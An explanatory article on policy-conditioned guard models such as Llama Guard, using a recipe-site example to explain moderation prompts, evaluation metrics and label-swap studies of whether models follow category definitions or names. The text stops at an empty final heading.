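# Guard models that follow user-supplied safety taxonomies

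## What a guard model is told and what it decides

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a text or conversation breaks safety rules. Companies that run chat assistants use guards to screen users' messages and the assistant's replies, and social platforms can use them to screen members' posts. The rules usually come as a safety taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories such as violence, self-harm or harassment, each with a name and usually a definition. Many guards learn one list in training and work only with that one. Others take the list from the prompt, so an operator can add or change a category by editing the prompt. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was the first widely known guard of this second kind.

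A user-supplied taxonomy only works if the guard model judges by the definitions in its prompt. The model has already learned a meaning for a word like "harassment" in training, and it may apply that meaning instead of the operator's.

Suppose a recipe site forbids any reference to alcohol, and a member posts a recipe for chicken in wine. The post violates the site's policy, but a model that applies an ordinary notion of harm will pass it as safe because the recipe isn't dangerous.

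### Where the guard sits

If a visitor asks the recipe site's chat assistant what to cook with chicken thighs and mushrooms, the question is innocent, but a reply suggesting chicken in wine breaks the rule. A guard that screens only the visitor's messages will miss it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats checking prompts and checking responses as separate tasks, because users generally ask for help and assistants provide it, and switches between them by rewording the instruction. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) defines the guard's job as a function that takes the user's prompt and the model's response and returns a label for each.

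A public post involves no assistant, so the guard judges only the post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including their pictures. In every case, the guard only gives a verdict, and the site's operator decides whether to delete the content, hide it or send it to a human editor.

The older way to build such a filter is to have people label thousands of texts under a policy and train a classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself and has to infer the rules from what the flagged texts have in common. The recipe site would need a large set of labelled recipes, and a new set whenever it changed its policy on, say, rum flavouring. Guards built on language models can have the same limitation.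 *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most of them are trained on a fixed set of categories and need retraining or relabelling to handle new ones.

A fixed-taxonomy guard computes a verdict *f*(*x*) from the content *x*. A policy-conditioned guard computes *f*(*x*, *P*), where *P* is the policy in force. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group, sets up the task in roughly this way. The correct verdict on the same content about chicken in wine can be "safe" under one site's policy and "violation" under another's.

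The two types are hard to tell apart in practice. *AdaGuard* (October 2026) lists Qwen3Guard among the guards that accept free-form policies at runtime. A different paper with the same short title, *AdaGuard* (September 2026), reports that the generative version of Qwen3Guard kept to its fixed safety taxonomy even when given a policy. The fact that a guard accepts a policy as input is therefore weak evidence that it follows the policy.

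### The parts of a guard prompt

Guard prompts differ in layout more than in content. There is an instruction, a list of category names, usually a definition for each, sometimes a few labelled examples, then the text to judge and a description of the answer the operator wants back. For the recipe site, a complete prompt without examples could read:

```
INSTRUCTION
Decide whether the text breaks the site's policy.
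Judge only by the category defined below.

CATEGORY
A1: Alcohol

This definition covers any reference to an alcoholic drink, including its use as an ingredient, whether or not any alcohol remains in the finished dish.

TEXT
Brown eight chicken thighs in butter. Add mushrooms,
onions and a bottle of red wine. Simmer for an hour.

OUTPUT
Write "safe" or "violation". After "violation", give
the code of the category.
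```

This is a zero-shot prompt, because the model sees no solved cases. A few-shot prompt is the same text with a block of labelled examples between the definition and the recipe:

```
EXAMPLES
"Steam the mussels in dry cider."            violation, A1
"Serve with a glass of cold beer."           violation, A1
"Glaze the ham with grape juice."            safe
"Dress the leaves with red wine vinegar."    safe
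```

The examples affect the model only through the prompt and don't change its weights. Inan and colleagues used two to four examples per category and chose "hard negatives" for the safe ones, meaning texts that look like violations but aren't. The vinegar line above is a hard negative. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* likewise recommends short examples from both sides of the boundary between safe and violating text, close to that boundary.

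Papers differ in what they call a zero-shot prompt. Inan and colleagues use the term whether the prompt gives only category names or also describes the categories. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a study of how language models label toxic text, uses it only for a prompt with just the task name and treats the definition as an addition. A "zero-shot" score in one paper may therefore reflect much less guidance than one in another.

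Real definitions also run far longer than the one above. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. Of Bluesky's total, just 242 words name and describe the labels. Another 1,574 give the principles behind them, and 1,198 spell out scope and exceptions. (Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so for the last part the researchers substituted the rules of Hive, the outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.)

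### Prior, definition, examples

If the recipe site's prompt gives only the name "Alcohol" and no definition, the model has to infer the meaning from its prior, which is what it already associates with alcohol as a category in a list of safety rules. Casanova and colleagues trace priors to all of training, from the web text used in pretraining to the human ratings that later shape the model's answers. For alcohol, the likely associations are under-age drinking, illegal sale and drink-driving. Llama Guard's own taxonomy puts alcohol under "Regulated or Controlled Substances" and prohibits only statements that encourage or help people to produce, transfer or consume it illegally, so the chicken would be allowed by that standard.

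Restoring the definition gives the model a second source, which here contradicts the first. Such conflicts are common wherever people write careful definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example from political science. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while the CAMEO coding scheme excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy from its protest class. A model that relies on its own idea of a protest cannot be right under both. Halterman and Keith warn that a model may rely on its own idea even when its prompt contains the full definitions.

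Examples are the remaining source, and they can help in two different ways. They can add a rule that the written text lacks. The site's definition doesn't mention wine vinegar, but the last example shows how to treat it. They can also resemble the case under review. Mussels in cider are similar enough to chicken in wine that a model could reach the right verdict on the chicken without applying the definition. But resemblance can also mislead. When Majumdar and colleagues filled the prompt with the ten past violations per label that were most similar to the post under review, the models flagged far too much, and "rude" was among the labels they overused. Examples typical of each label worked better.

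Ordinary accuracy does not show whether a verdict came from the recipe site's definition or from a general notion of harm. The examples are four texts that the site might receive, each with the verdict that follows from the site's definition and the verdict that a general notion of harm would give.

| Text | General notion of harm | Site's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | safe | safe |
| How to buy vodka at fifteen | violation | violation |
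| Chicken in wine | safe | violation |
| A crude insult aimed at the cook | violation | safe |

The insult counts as safe only because this one-category policy does not cover it, and a sensible site would have another rule that does. Tomato soup and the vodka question can't be used to test whether the guard uses the policy, since it classifies both correctly either way. If 90 texts in a test of 100 resemble those two, a guard that ignores the definition still scores 90%, and only the other ten texts measure whether it uses the definition.

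The Bluesky experiment has the same difficulty. On random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on F1 (a measure explained below) when guided by the full written policy and 0.59 when guided by typical past decisions. It could have reached its verdicts in different ways despite the similar scores. Majumdar and colleagues also found that detailed rules raised scores by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, so the added text did change the verdicts. It is harder to tell whether the models applied the particular rules or just became more lenient, because most of the posts were harmless and leniency alone would also raise the score.

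An experimenter has to make the sources disagree to separate their effects. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on the examples because, in a normal few-shot test, prior knowledge and the examples can each lead to the right answer. The label-swap test applies this method to definitions by attaching each one to a different category name.

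### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose the recipe site receives 100 texts and 20 of them break the alcohol rule. The guard flags 25 texts, of which 15 are real violations and 10 are false alarms. It misses the other 5 violations.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it: 15 / 25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of violations that the guard caught: 15 / 20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

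F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The guard also correctly passed 70 innocent texts, so its accuracy is 85%. That is only slightly better than the 80% a guard would score if it judged cooking wine by general harmfulness and flagged nothing, which would give it a recall of zero.

Accuracy becomes more misleading as violations become rarer. Human annotators found that only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts broke the rules, so a filter that never flagged anything would have been 97.3% accurate. Bluesky's own moderation system was close to that. Everything it flagged was a violation (precision 1.00), but it missed nearly nine in ten violations (recall 0.12), giving an F1 of 0.22. Rarity also lowers precision. The guard in the worked example wrongly flags 10 of 80 innocent texts. With the same error rates, on 1,000 posts with Bluesky's share of violations, it would catch about 20 of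 the 27 violations and wrongly flag about 120 innocent posts, for a precision of about 0.14. Precision and F1 figures are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of violations.

These numbers all apply to a guard with a fixed threshold for flagging. Many guards produce a score first. Llama Guard's score is the probability that the first word of its answer is "unsafe", and the operator picks the threshold above which a text is flagged. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where each request can include its own threshold between 0 and 1 and its own list of active categories. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses.

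AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a guard's performance across all thresholds. At a strict threshold, the recipe site's guard might flag 10 texts, 9 of them correctly (precision 0.90, recall 0.45). At a loose one, it might flag 50, 19 of them correctly (precision 0.38, recall 0.95). These points, the original one and all those in between form a curve, and AUPRC is the area beneath it. A perfect guard gets 1. A guard that assigns scores at random gets about the share of violations in the data, here 0.20. AUPRC measures how well the guard ranks violations above innocent texts, but does not show where an operator should set the threshold. Calculating it also requires a score for each text. Inan and colleagues could not calculate it for GPT-4, which gave them labels without probabilities, so they used precision, recall and F1 for that comparison.

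### One verdict or several

Suppose the recipe site adds two rules to its existing one, against advertising and against unlabelled nuts, and the chicken recipe ends with a link to a shop that sells casseroles.

A binary verdict gives one answer for the whole policy, in this case "violation". Per-category verdicts answer each rule separately, in this case yes for alcohol, yes for advertising and no for nuts. The operator can get them by running the guard once per rule with only that rule in the prompt, which Inan and colleagues call "1-vs-all". Each answer can then have its own score and threshold. A multi-label verdict comes from one pass over the full policy and lists every category the text violates, in this case alcohol and advertising. Llama Guard's format combines the binary and multi-label forms, with "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second.

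The choice affects what a test can detect. A guard that flags the shop link but not the wine will answer "violation", and a binary test will count that as correct. *DynaGuard* (2025) ran Llama Guard on a custom policy by adding the policy as a fifteenth category below the guard's existing fourteen. An "unsafe" answer could then come from the new policy or from any of the old categories, and only the second line of the answer would show which.

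Asking for the complete list closes the gap but makes the test much harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asks for the full set of violated rules and reports how often a model gets it exactly right. A guard that answers only "advertising" for the chicken recipe fails on that measure, even though its binary verdict and two of its three per-category verdicts are correct.

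## Llama Guard: replacing the category list in the prompt

When Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, companies could already screen chatbot conversations with tools built for online comments and posts. Google's Perspective API scored text for toxicity, insults and threats. OpenAI's moderation API covered eleven categories such as hate and self-harm, and Microsoft's Azure service covered four. Inan and colleagues objected that each tool enforced one fixed policy, and that customers couldn't retrain the tools because they had only API access. Llama Guard took its categories from the prompt, and Meta published the weights so that developers could also fine-tune it.

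The base model was Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models. The team chose it mainly because a small guard is cheaper to run.

### Six categories and their training data

Llama Guard's own taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Criminal planning is a catch-all, used only for text that fits none of the other five.

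To build the training data, Meta took the first human message from each of a set of conversations that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. An internal Llama model wrote replies to these messages, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's in-house red team then labelled both the messages and the replies. Meta used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 prompt-response pairs for training and the rest for testing.

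The categories vary widely in size. The red team labelled 7,228 prompts as safe and 3,915 as criminal planning, but only 166 as guns and 89 as self-harm. The counts for all categories add up to exactly 13,997, the total number of prompts, so each prompt apparently got one label, even though the guard's answer format allows several.

Llama Guard was trained with more than the category names. For each category, the prompt for the first Llama Guard in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists things an assistant "should not" do and things it "can" do. Under guns, for instance, the assistant can discuss the arguments for and against owning one. The wording doesn't always match the paper's. The paper's summary of the substances category covers only illegal activity, whereas the prompt forbids encouraging people to consume regulated substances, including alcohol, even when doing so is legal.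 Recommending a wine with dinner is therefore acceptable under the summary but arguably violates the prompt. An operator who edits a definition needs the guard to respond to differences of about this size.

### Training the guard to use the list

If every training prompt contained the same six categories, a model could ignore the list and still learn to give the right answers. Inan and colleagues therefore included different subsets of the full taxonomy in the training prompts, to teach the guard to judge only by the categories in the prompt.

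The correct answer is the list of categories in the prompt that the text violates, or "safe" if there are none. In some training examples, the team dropped a random number of categories that the text did not violate from the prompt, which left the answer unchanged. In others, they dropped every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next so that the model couldn't memorize that "O3", say, always means criminal planning.

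Here is how an invented request for help with stealing a car would look under each edit:

| Categories in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| All six, with criminal planning as O3 | unsafe, O3 |
| Sexual content and self-harm dropped, criminal planning now O1 | unsafe, O1 |
| Criminal planning dropped, the other five kept | safe |

The last row matters most because it removes the violated category and flips the label to "safe", so the correct verdict for the same text depends on the list. Dropping only irrelevant categories never changes "unsafe" to "safe", so a model that ignored the list would still get every binary verdict right and would get only the category number wrong.

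The training appears to have worked, at least for the guard's own categories. Inan and colleagues scored each category with a 1-vs-all method that counted every other text, harmful or not, as a negative. Of the 6,769 harmful prompts in the full dataset, 166 concern guns. A guard that gave all harmful prompts the same high score would rank the gun prompts no higher than the rest, and its AUPRC would be around 166 / 6,769, or 0.025. Llama Guard scored 0.798. For self-harm, the same calculation gives 0.013, and Llama Guard scored 0.842. The test set is a random quarter of the data, so the proportions should be similar, though it would contain only about 40 prompts on guns and 20 on self-harm. The guard clearly used the list to decide which kind of harm to look for.

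Llama Guard could have learned to follow the category list from the category names alone. The paper describes no training step that rewrites a definition or adds a category from outside the original six. "Guns and illegal weapons" always came with the same rules, so a model that relied on the heading and ignored the text beneath it would have done just as well in training.

### OpenAI's categories in the prompt

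To test whether Llama Guard could work with someone else's taxonomy, Inan and colleagues used a public dataset of 1,680 examples that OpenAI had labelled under the categories of its moderation API. They ran the model with three different prompts and evaluated its verdicts of safe or unsafe.

| System | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, its own six categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
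| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 |
| Perspective API | 0.787 |

The paper's main result from this test is the 0.872 that Llama Guard scored with a few examples in its prompt. That score beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own dataset, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar data and Meta had trained Llama Guard on a different policy. Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting a guard through the prompt is effective and takes fewer resources than fine-tuning.

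The score rose from 0.837 to 0.847 when the taxonomy changed. This small increase is more informative about whether the guard follows the list, but Inan and colleagues give no error margins, and with 1,680 examples a difference of 0.010 could be partly due to chance.

One explanation is that the guard mostly ignored the new list and kept applying the categories it had learned in training. Another is that the two taxonomies agree about most harmful texts, so even a guard that followed the new list perfectly might have gained very little. Under both, a graphic threat is unsafe and a question about the weather is safe. Perspective takes no policy and mainly looks for toxic comments, yet it still reached 0.787, which suggests this kind of overlap. A guard can therefore get most of the dataset right without consulting the policy, as it can with the tomato soup and the vodka question from the recipe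 site.

The jump from 0.847 to 0.872 is bigger, but its cause is not entirely clear. In the results table, only the 0.872 prompt has descriptions. In the text, Inan and colleagues write that the 0.847 prompt already had short descriptions. If the text is right, the examples produced the whole gain of 0.025, and a handful of them raised the score more than swapping the entire taxonomy did. We can't tell from the higher score whether the examples taught the guard OpenAI's rules or helped in some other way, which is a question for the experiments with swapped labels.

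### Right verdict, wrong category

Suppose a commenter calls for burning down the homes of an ethnic minority. OpenAI's taxonomy has separate categories for hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. If the correct label is hate that calls for violence but the guard flags the comment as violence, its binary verdict of "unsafe" is still right. When scored by category, the guard has made two errors, a false negative for hate that calls for violence and a false positive for violence.

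A guard that can't separate the categories at all will wrongly flag many comments. For example, a set of ten comments might contain two hateful threats, two hateful remarks without a threat, two threats without hate, and four harmless comments, with just one correct label for each harmful comment. The guard will flag the same six comments whichever of the three harmful categories is in its prompt, so four of the six flags will be wrong each time.

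| Task | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hate calling for violence only | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hate only | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Violence only | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Llama Guard's per-category scores on the OpenAI dataset were lower than its binary score. Inan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the taxonomies. Llama Guard's list combines hate, hate calling for violence, and violence into one category, and it has no specific guidance for sexual content involving minors, harassment, or graphic violence.

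This explanation implies that the guard's training categories still shaped its verdicts, even though following the prompt would have given a better score. Each prompt in these runs contained one of OpenAI's categories instead of the guard's own list, with an instruction to flag only violations of that category. If the guard had judged purely by its prompt, it would not have mattered what its training taxonomy merged or left out. It is hard to tell how much the training categories affected the verdicts, because hate is difficult to distinguish from hateful threats even with good definitions, and rare categories have lower AUPRC in any case, since there are more texts to confuse them with.

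Examples helped here too. Few-shot prompts narrowed the per-category gaps compared with zero-shot prompts.

### What fine-tuning added to the base model

The team also compared Llama Guard with its base model to test whether training on Meta's six categories helps or hurts when the guard is later given a different taxonomy. They used ToxicChat, a benchmark of about 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and AI systems, each with a single label of toxic or not toxic.

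When prompted zero-shot, the base model, Llama 2 7B, produced malformed text instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so the team recorded its AUPRC as zero. Llama Guard scored 0.626 with ToxicChat's policy in its prompt, ahead of OpenAI's API at 0.588 and Perspective at 0.532. Llama 2's zero reflects its failure to answer in the required format rather than what it knew about toxicity, and fine-tuning on thousands of correctly formatted answers would be expected to fix that failure.

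The team then fine-tuned both models on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard, which had already been trained on one safety taxonomy, needed only 20% of the data to perform about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it, and could do better when given the same amount. That is useful to an operator who is willing to fine-tune for a new taxonomy, but it doesn't show that the guard would follow a new definition given only in a prompt. A model that had just learned to recognize harmful text in general would also have had a head start on ToxicChat.

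Inan and colleagues report success with zero-shot and few-shot prompts for other new policies, but give no figures beyond the public benchmarks. They also caution that the guard's common-sense knowledge is limited by its training data, above all its pretraining data, so it may misjudge matters the data doesn't cover. Custom taxonomies make such errors more likely because operators can write rules about subjects the base model knows little about.

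### Later versions and custom categories

In April 2024 Meta released Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3. Its eleven categories replaced the original six and were adapted from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Some of the new categories, such as privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice (financial, medical or legal), had no counterpart in the first list.

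On a test set for the new taxonomy, Meta measured an F1 of 0.665 for the original Llama Guard and 0.915 for Llama Guard 2. The older guard raised fewer false alarms than Llama Guard 2, so its low F1 must come from missed violations. Meta attributes the low score to the move from six categories to eleven, which did not match the older guard's training. It does not specify whether the older guard had the new list in its prompt during the test. If it did, the result is direct evidence that a guard given the new categories still missed many of the new harms. If it didn't, the result only shows that the guard kept applying its old categories.

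Meta also trained Llama Guard 2 on a new kind of example, to address the gap left by the first version's training. It had a larger model, Llama 2 70B, write an alternative policy description that would flip the label of an existing labelled text. The guard can no longer infer the label of such an example from the category list, because the label depends on the description. Meta does not report how many of these examples it used or what the guard would have scored without them.

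Developers soon tried categories far from the usual harms. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 described a policy for a bank's chatbot that ruled out politics and competitors of JP Morgan. In the test conversation, a customer asks about savings rates and then about getting the same account at Goldman Sachs. Llama Guard 2 kept answering "safe". Meta acknowledged on the same forum that the guard might generalize poorly to categories unlike those of ordinary content moderation. With the developer's prompt, the guard gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.020. A longer definition, which banned any mention of competitors and named Goldman Sachs as a possible one, raised it to 0.148. Meta also tried adding a note after the conversation, saying that Goldman Sachs competes with JP Morgan and that the conversation therefore engages with a competitor, which gave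 0.202.

In this single conversation, the guard did respond to the definition, since its score rose sevenfold when the definition became more explicit. But even the higher score, 0.202, was far below 0.5, the threshold Meta used in its own evaluations. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the low score, because the note supplied both the knowledge and the conclusion. A more likely explanation is that asking about a rival bank looks nothing like the harms the guard had learned to flag. Meta advised fine-tuning on the custom taxonomy, writing fuller guidelines or choosing a different threshold.

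Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 also encourages developers to tune the guard for custom policies, and illustrates the benefit with BeaverTails, a dataset with a lower bar for calling a text unsafe. Fine-tuning on BeaverTails raised the guard's F1 on that dataset from 0.736 to 0.852, but also raised its false positive rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Yet when stevenxu124 asked for samples in *How to use a custom taxonomy?*, Meta simply advised changing the taxonomy in the prompt template and describing the guidelines in detail.

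The list then grew to fourteen categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for the July 2024 version, adds defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a chatbot run programs). Llama Guard 2 left out defamation and elections because judging them requires up-to-date facts, and Meta still recommends more complex systems where those categories matter a lot. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the card for the 2025 version, lists the same fourteen categories but applies the code-interpreter category only to text. Neither card mentions training examples with flipped policy descriptions.

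| Version | Base model | Default categories | Meta's guidance on custom categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | 6 | Adapt the categories through the prompt |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Edit the prompt template; fine-tune for better results |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Card links to recipes for customizing the guard |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Card gives code for replacing or excluding categories |
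| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12B | 14 | Nothing on the card; separate documentation allows it |

Meta still documents support for custom categories, though not always in the model card. The card for the smallest version, *Llama Guard 3 1B*, is the most explicit and shows developers how to pass in a custom category with a line of code. For Llama Guard 4, developers have to follow a link to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which states that they can customize the categories and descriptions for zero-shot or few-shot prompting.

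In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a paper on image guards, outside researchers Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) class Llama Guard as having fourteen fixed categories. They write that an operator can exempt a category but must retrain the guard to make structural changes to the taxonomy. Their account is stricter than Meta's documentation, which describes what developers may put in the prompt. It fits the first version's training fairly well, because Inan and colleagues trained that version to handle only one kind of policy change, the deletion of categories.

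## Swapped labels: whether models follow definitions, names or examples

The first Llama Guard's test scores don't show whether it followed the category names in its prompt or the definitions beneath them. An experimenter can tell which by pairing each definition with a different category's name and checking which label the model picks. Several teams have run this label-swap test, mostly on general language models and political texts. The models usually followed the names' familiar meanings more closely than the definitions.

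### The test with two categories

Suppose the recipe site has these two rules:

```
Harassment:   text that insults or threatens a person
Advertising:  text that promotes something for sale
```

A visitor comments, "My shop has casserole dishes at half price this week." The correct answer is "Advertising", and a model could reach it from the name or from the definition. The experimenter then exchanges the definitions and leaves the rest of the prompt alone:

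```
Harassment:   text that promotes something for sale
Advertising:  text that insults or threatens a person
```

The correct answer for the same comment is now "Harassment", because the definition under that name describes it. A model that still answers "Advertising" is following the word's usual meaning. The experimenter repeats this on many texts that people have already labelled and counts how often the model gives the new label and how often the old one.

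Two categories make a weak test, because a model that guesses will match the new label half the time. With more categories, a confused model can also give answers that match neither label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, set up this fuller version. Each category *j* has a name *ℓ(j)* and a definition *d(j)*. A rearrangement *π* moves every definition to a different name, so *π(j)* ≠ *j* for every category. For a text that people placed in category *j*, there are four possible outcomes:

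| The model answers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| *ℓ(π(j))*, the name now attached to the matching definition | followed the definition |
| *ℓ(j)*, the name people originally gave | kept the original label |
| any other name on the list | other |
| anything else | invalid |

A milder variant replaces the names with placeholders such as LABEL_1 and LABEL_2. The placeholders carry no meaning but don't contradict the definitions, so a model that can use definitions should do about as well as it did with the original names.

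### From political texts to moderation

This matters to political scientists, who use codebooks to turn news reports and speeches into data. Like a moderation policy, a codebook has category names, definitions, exclusions and sometimes examples. A model that ignores the codebook counts something other than what the researchers defined.

Three datasets recur in these studies. The Crowd Counting Consortium's protest data has eight categories, such as "rally", "march" and "demonstration". The BFRS dataset covers political violence in Pakistan and has twelve categories, including "riot", "assassination" and "terrorism". The Manifesto Project sorts sentences from party platforms by policy, and Mishra and colleagues use 49 of its categories.

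Much of this resembles moderation, because the category names are ordinary words and the definitions depart from their ordinary meanings in small ways. For instance, the BFRS category for riots does not apply if one of the groups involved is a police force. Some of the models are also relevant to guards. Llama 3.1 8B, used in several of the experiments, is the base model of Llama Guard 3 8B.

But a political text in these datasets always gets exactly one label, while a guard must first decide whether a text violates the policy. In the recipe site's swap, both names stand for violations, so a guard that mixed them up would still flag the casserole advert. A swap can change the verdict of "safe" or "violation" only if it exchanges a forbidden category with a permitted one. The studies also didn't test any dedicated guards. Safety training could tie a guard's category names more firmly to fixed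 meanings, or less firmly if the training covers many policies, so the experiments are better evidence about base models than about finished guards.

### Finding a definition and applying it

Halterman and Keith posted *Codebook LLMs* as a preprint in 2024, and the journal *Political Analysis* published it in a 2026 issue. They designed seven tests of whether a model can use a codebook and ran them on the BFRS data, starting with four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

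The easiest tests check whether the model can find things in its prompt. The model has to answer only with labels from the codebook, name the right category when the text to classify is a definition copied word for word from the codebook, and label the codebook's own examples. Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-8B did well on all three tests, so their later failures are unlikely to come from being unable to find the definitions. OLMo-7B did so badly that Halterman and Keith dropped it.

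The next test reverses or shuffles the order of the categories. This should not affect the answers, but it changed some of them for every model.

Another test adds an arbitrary exclusion. Halterman and Keith added a codebook rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserted the sentence "And we also support elephants" into the document. They tested all four combinations of including or omitting the rule and the sentence. A model that applies the codebook should reject the category only when both are present, and they counted a model as consistent only if it got all four combinations right. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, the two models they kept for the later tests, did poorly.

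The same two models also scored lower when the categories had placeholder names and when the names were swapped. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models rely on what the names mean. The drop with placeholders is good evidence of this, because a placeholder has no meaning that could conflict with the definition.

They also tested Mistral-7B with parts of the codebook removed. Its F1 was 0.53 with the full codebook and 0.29 with only the label names. Adding definitions to the names lowered the score to 0.20, which is a bad sign for whether models follow definitions, though this is one model on one dataset. Formatting also had a large effect, since removing just the closing reminder about how to answer lowered the full codebook's score from 0.53 to 0.42.

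Some errors show how a model can fail to follow a definition it has been given. One news report contained the word "rally" in its first sentence, and Mistral-7B labelled it as a rally although the event fit the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Another text, a sentence from a party platform, called for more education funding. The model labelled it as welfare, with education as an alternative, even though the codebook's welfare entry explicitly excludes education.

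### Longer definitions and better scores

An operator whose guard misreads a category will usually try writing a fuller definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. The task is to read a news report and sort what one political actor did to another into one of fifteen categories. The distinctions can be fine. The correct label for an activist's hunger strike against the security forces is "threaten" if he announces it, "protest" if he carries it out, and "yield" if he ends it after negotiations.

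In tests by He and colleagues, four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.457 when given only the names of fifteen categories. Short definitions raised this to 0.574, and an enriched codebook, with examples and rules for often-confused cases, raised it to 0.633. When the categories were merged into two, cooperation and conflict, the same enrichment raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914. Careful definitions matter most for telling neighbouring categories apart, so a test that uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" may show little benefit from them.

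The models' answers were still unstable despite the better scores. Reversing the order of the entries in the enriched codebook changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of 312 texts. Accuracy only moved from 0.619 to 0.625 because the reversal introduced about as many errors as it corrected. If a guard had the same weakness, rearranging the policy could change how it treats about one post in five, and an operator could not detect this from a benchmark score.

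He and colleagues then changed the names on the same 312 texts. The results below are averages across the four models. The first column is accuracy and the other two are F1, so the comparison across columns is only approximate.

| Prompt | Normal names | Placeholder names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
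| Enriched codebook with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Examples without full definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

With placeholder names, the models kept most of their performance if they had definitions but lost most of it if they had only examples. Evidently, they can match a text to a definition without an informative name. With swapped names, they nearly always failed, and they did no better with the enriched codebook than with the short one.

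Part of that failure may come from the prompts. He et al. renamed the categories but left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, along with the original examples of how to answer, so the prompts gave contradictory guidance. They caution that they cannot tell from the scores how much of the failure comes from these contradictions and how much from the names' familiar meanings.

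### Wrong definitions of hate speech

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) contains the experiment closest to moderation. One of its four datasets, HateXplain, sorts texts into "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", so some of the swaps exchange a forbidden category with a permitted one, "normal".

The team tested all six ways to pair three names with three definitions. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers no better than chance and −1 for complete disagreement.

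| Model | Correct pairing | Average of the five wrong pairings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that models rely heavily on the supplied definitions. This inference requires that answers still be scored against the dataset's original labels after a swap, and in that case the drops look too small to support it. With three equally common labels, a model that followed every definition perfectly would average about −0.2 over the wrong pairings. It would match the original label a third of the time under the three pairings that leave one definition in place, and never under the other two. GPT-4's 0.27 is much closer to its normal score than to −0.2, which suggests that it mostly kept the original meanings. Phi-3 moved further, and Mistral-7B started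 too close to chance for its result to be informative.

The team also kept the names but made the definitions wrong. On hate speech, GPT-4 scored 0.31 with incorrect definitions, 0.36 with slightly incorrect ones and 0.44 with correct ones. The other three models also did best with correct definitions. These differences are small. GPT-4's score with correct definitions varied between 0.36, 0.42 and 0.44 across three experiments in the paper, so gaps of a few hundredths deserve little weight.

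Expert definitions improved all four models' results on HateXplain but worsened them on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models already understand that task well and that definitions interfere. Casanova and colleagues study such prior knowledge directly. When the definitions for the sentence task were plainly wrong, GPT-4 identified the conflict and declined to answer. A guard model that did this would catch a badly written policy but leave the operator without a verdict.

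### Which label the models chose

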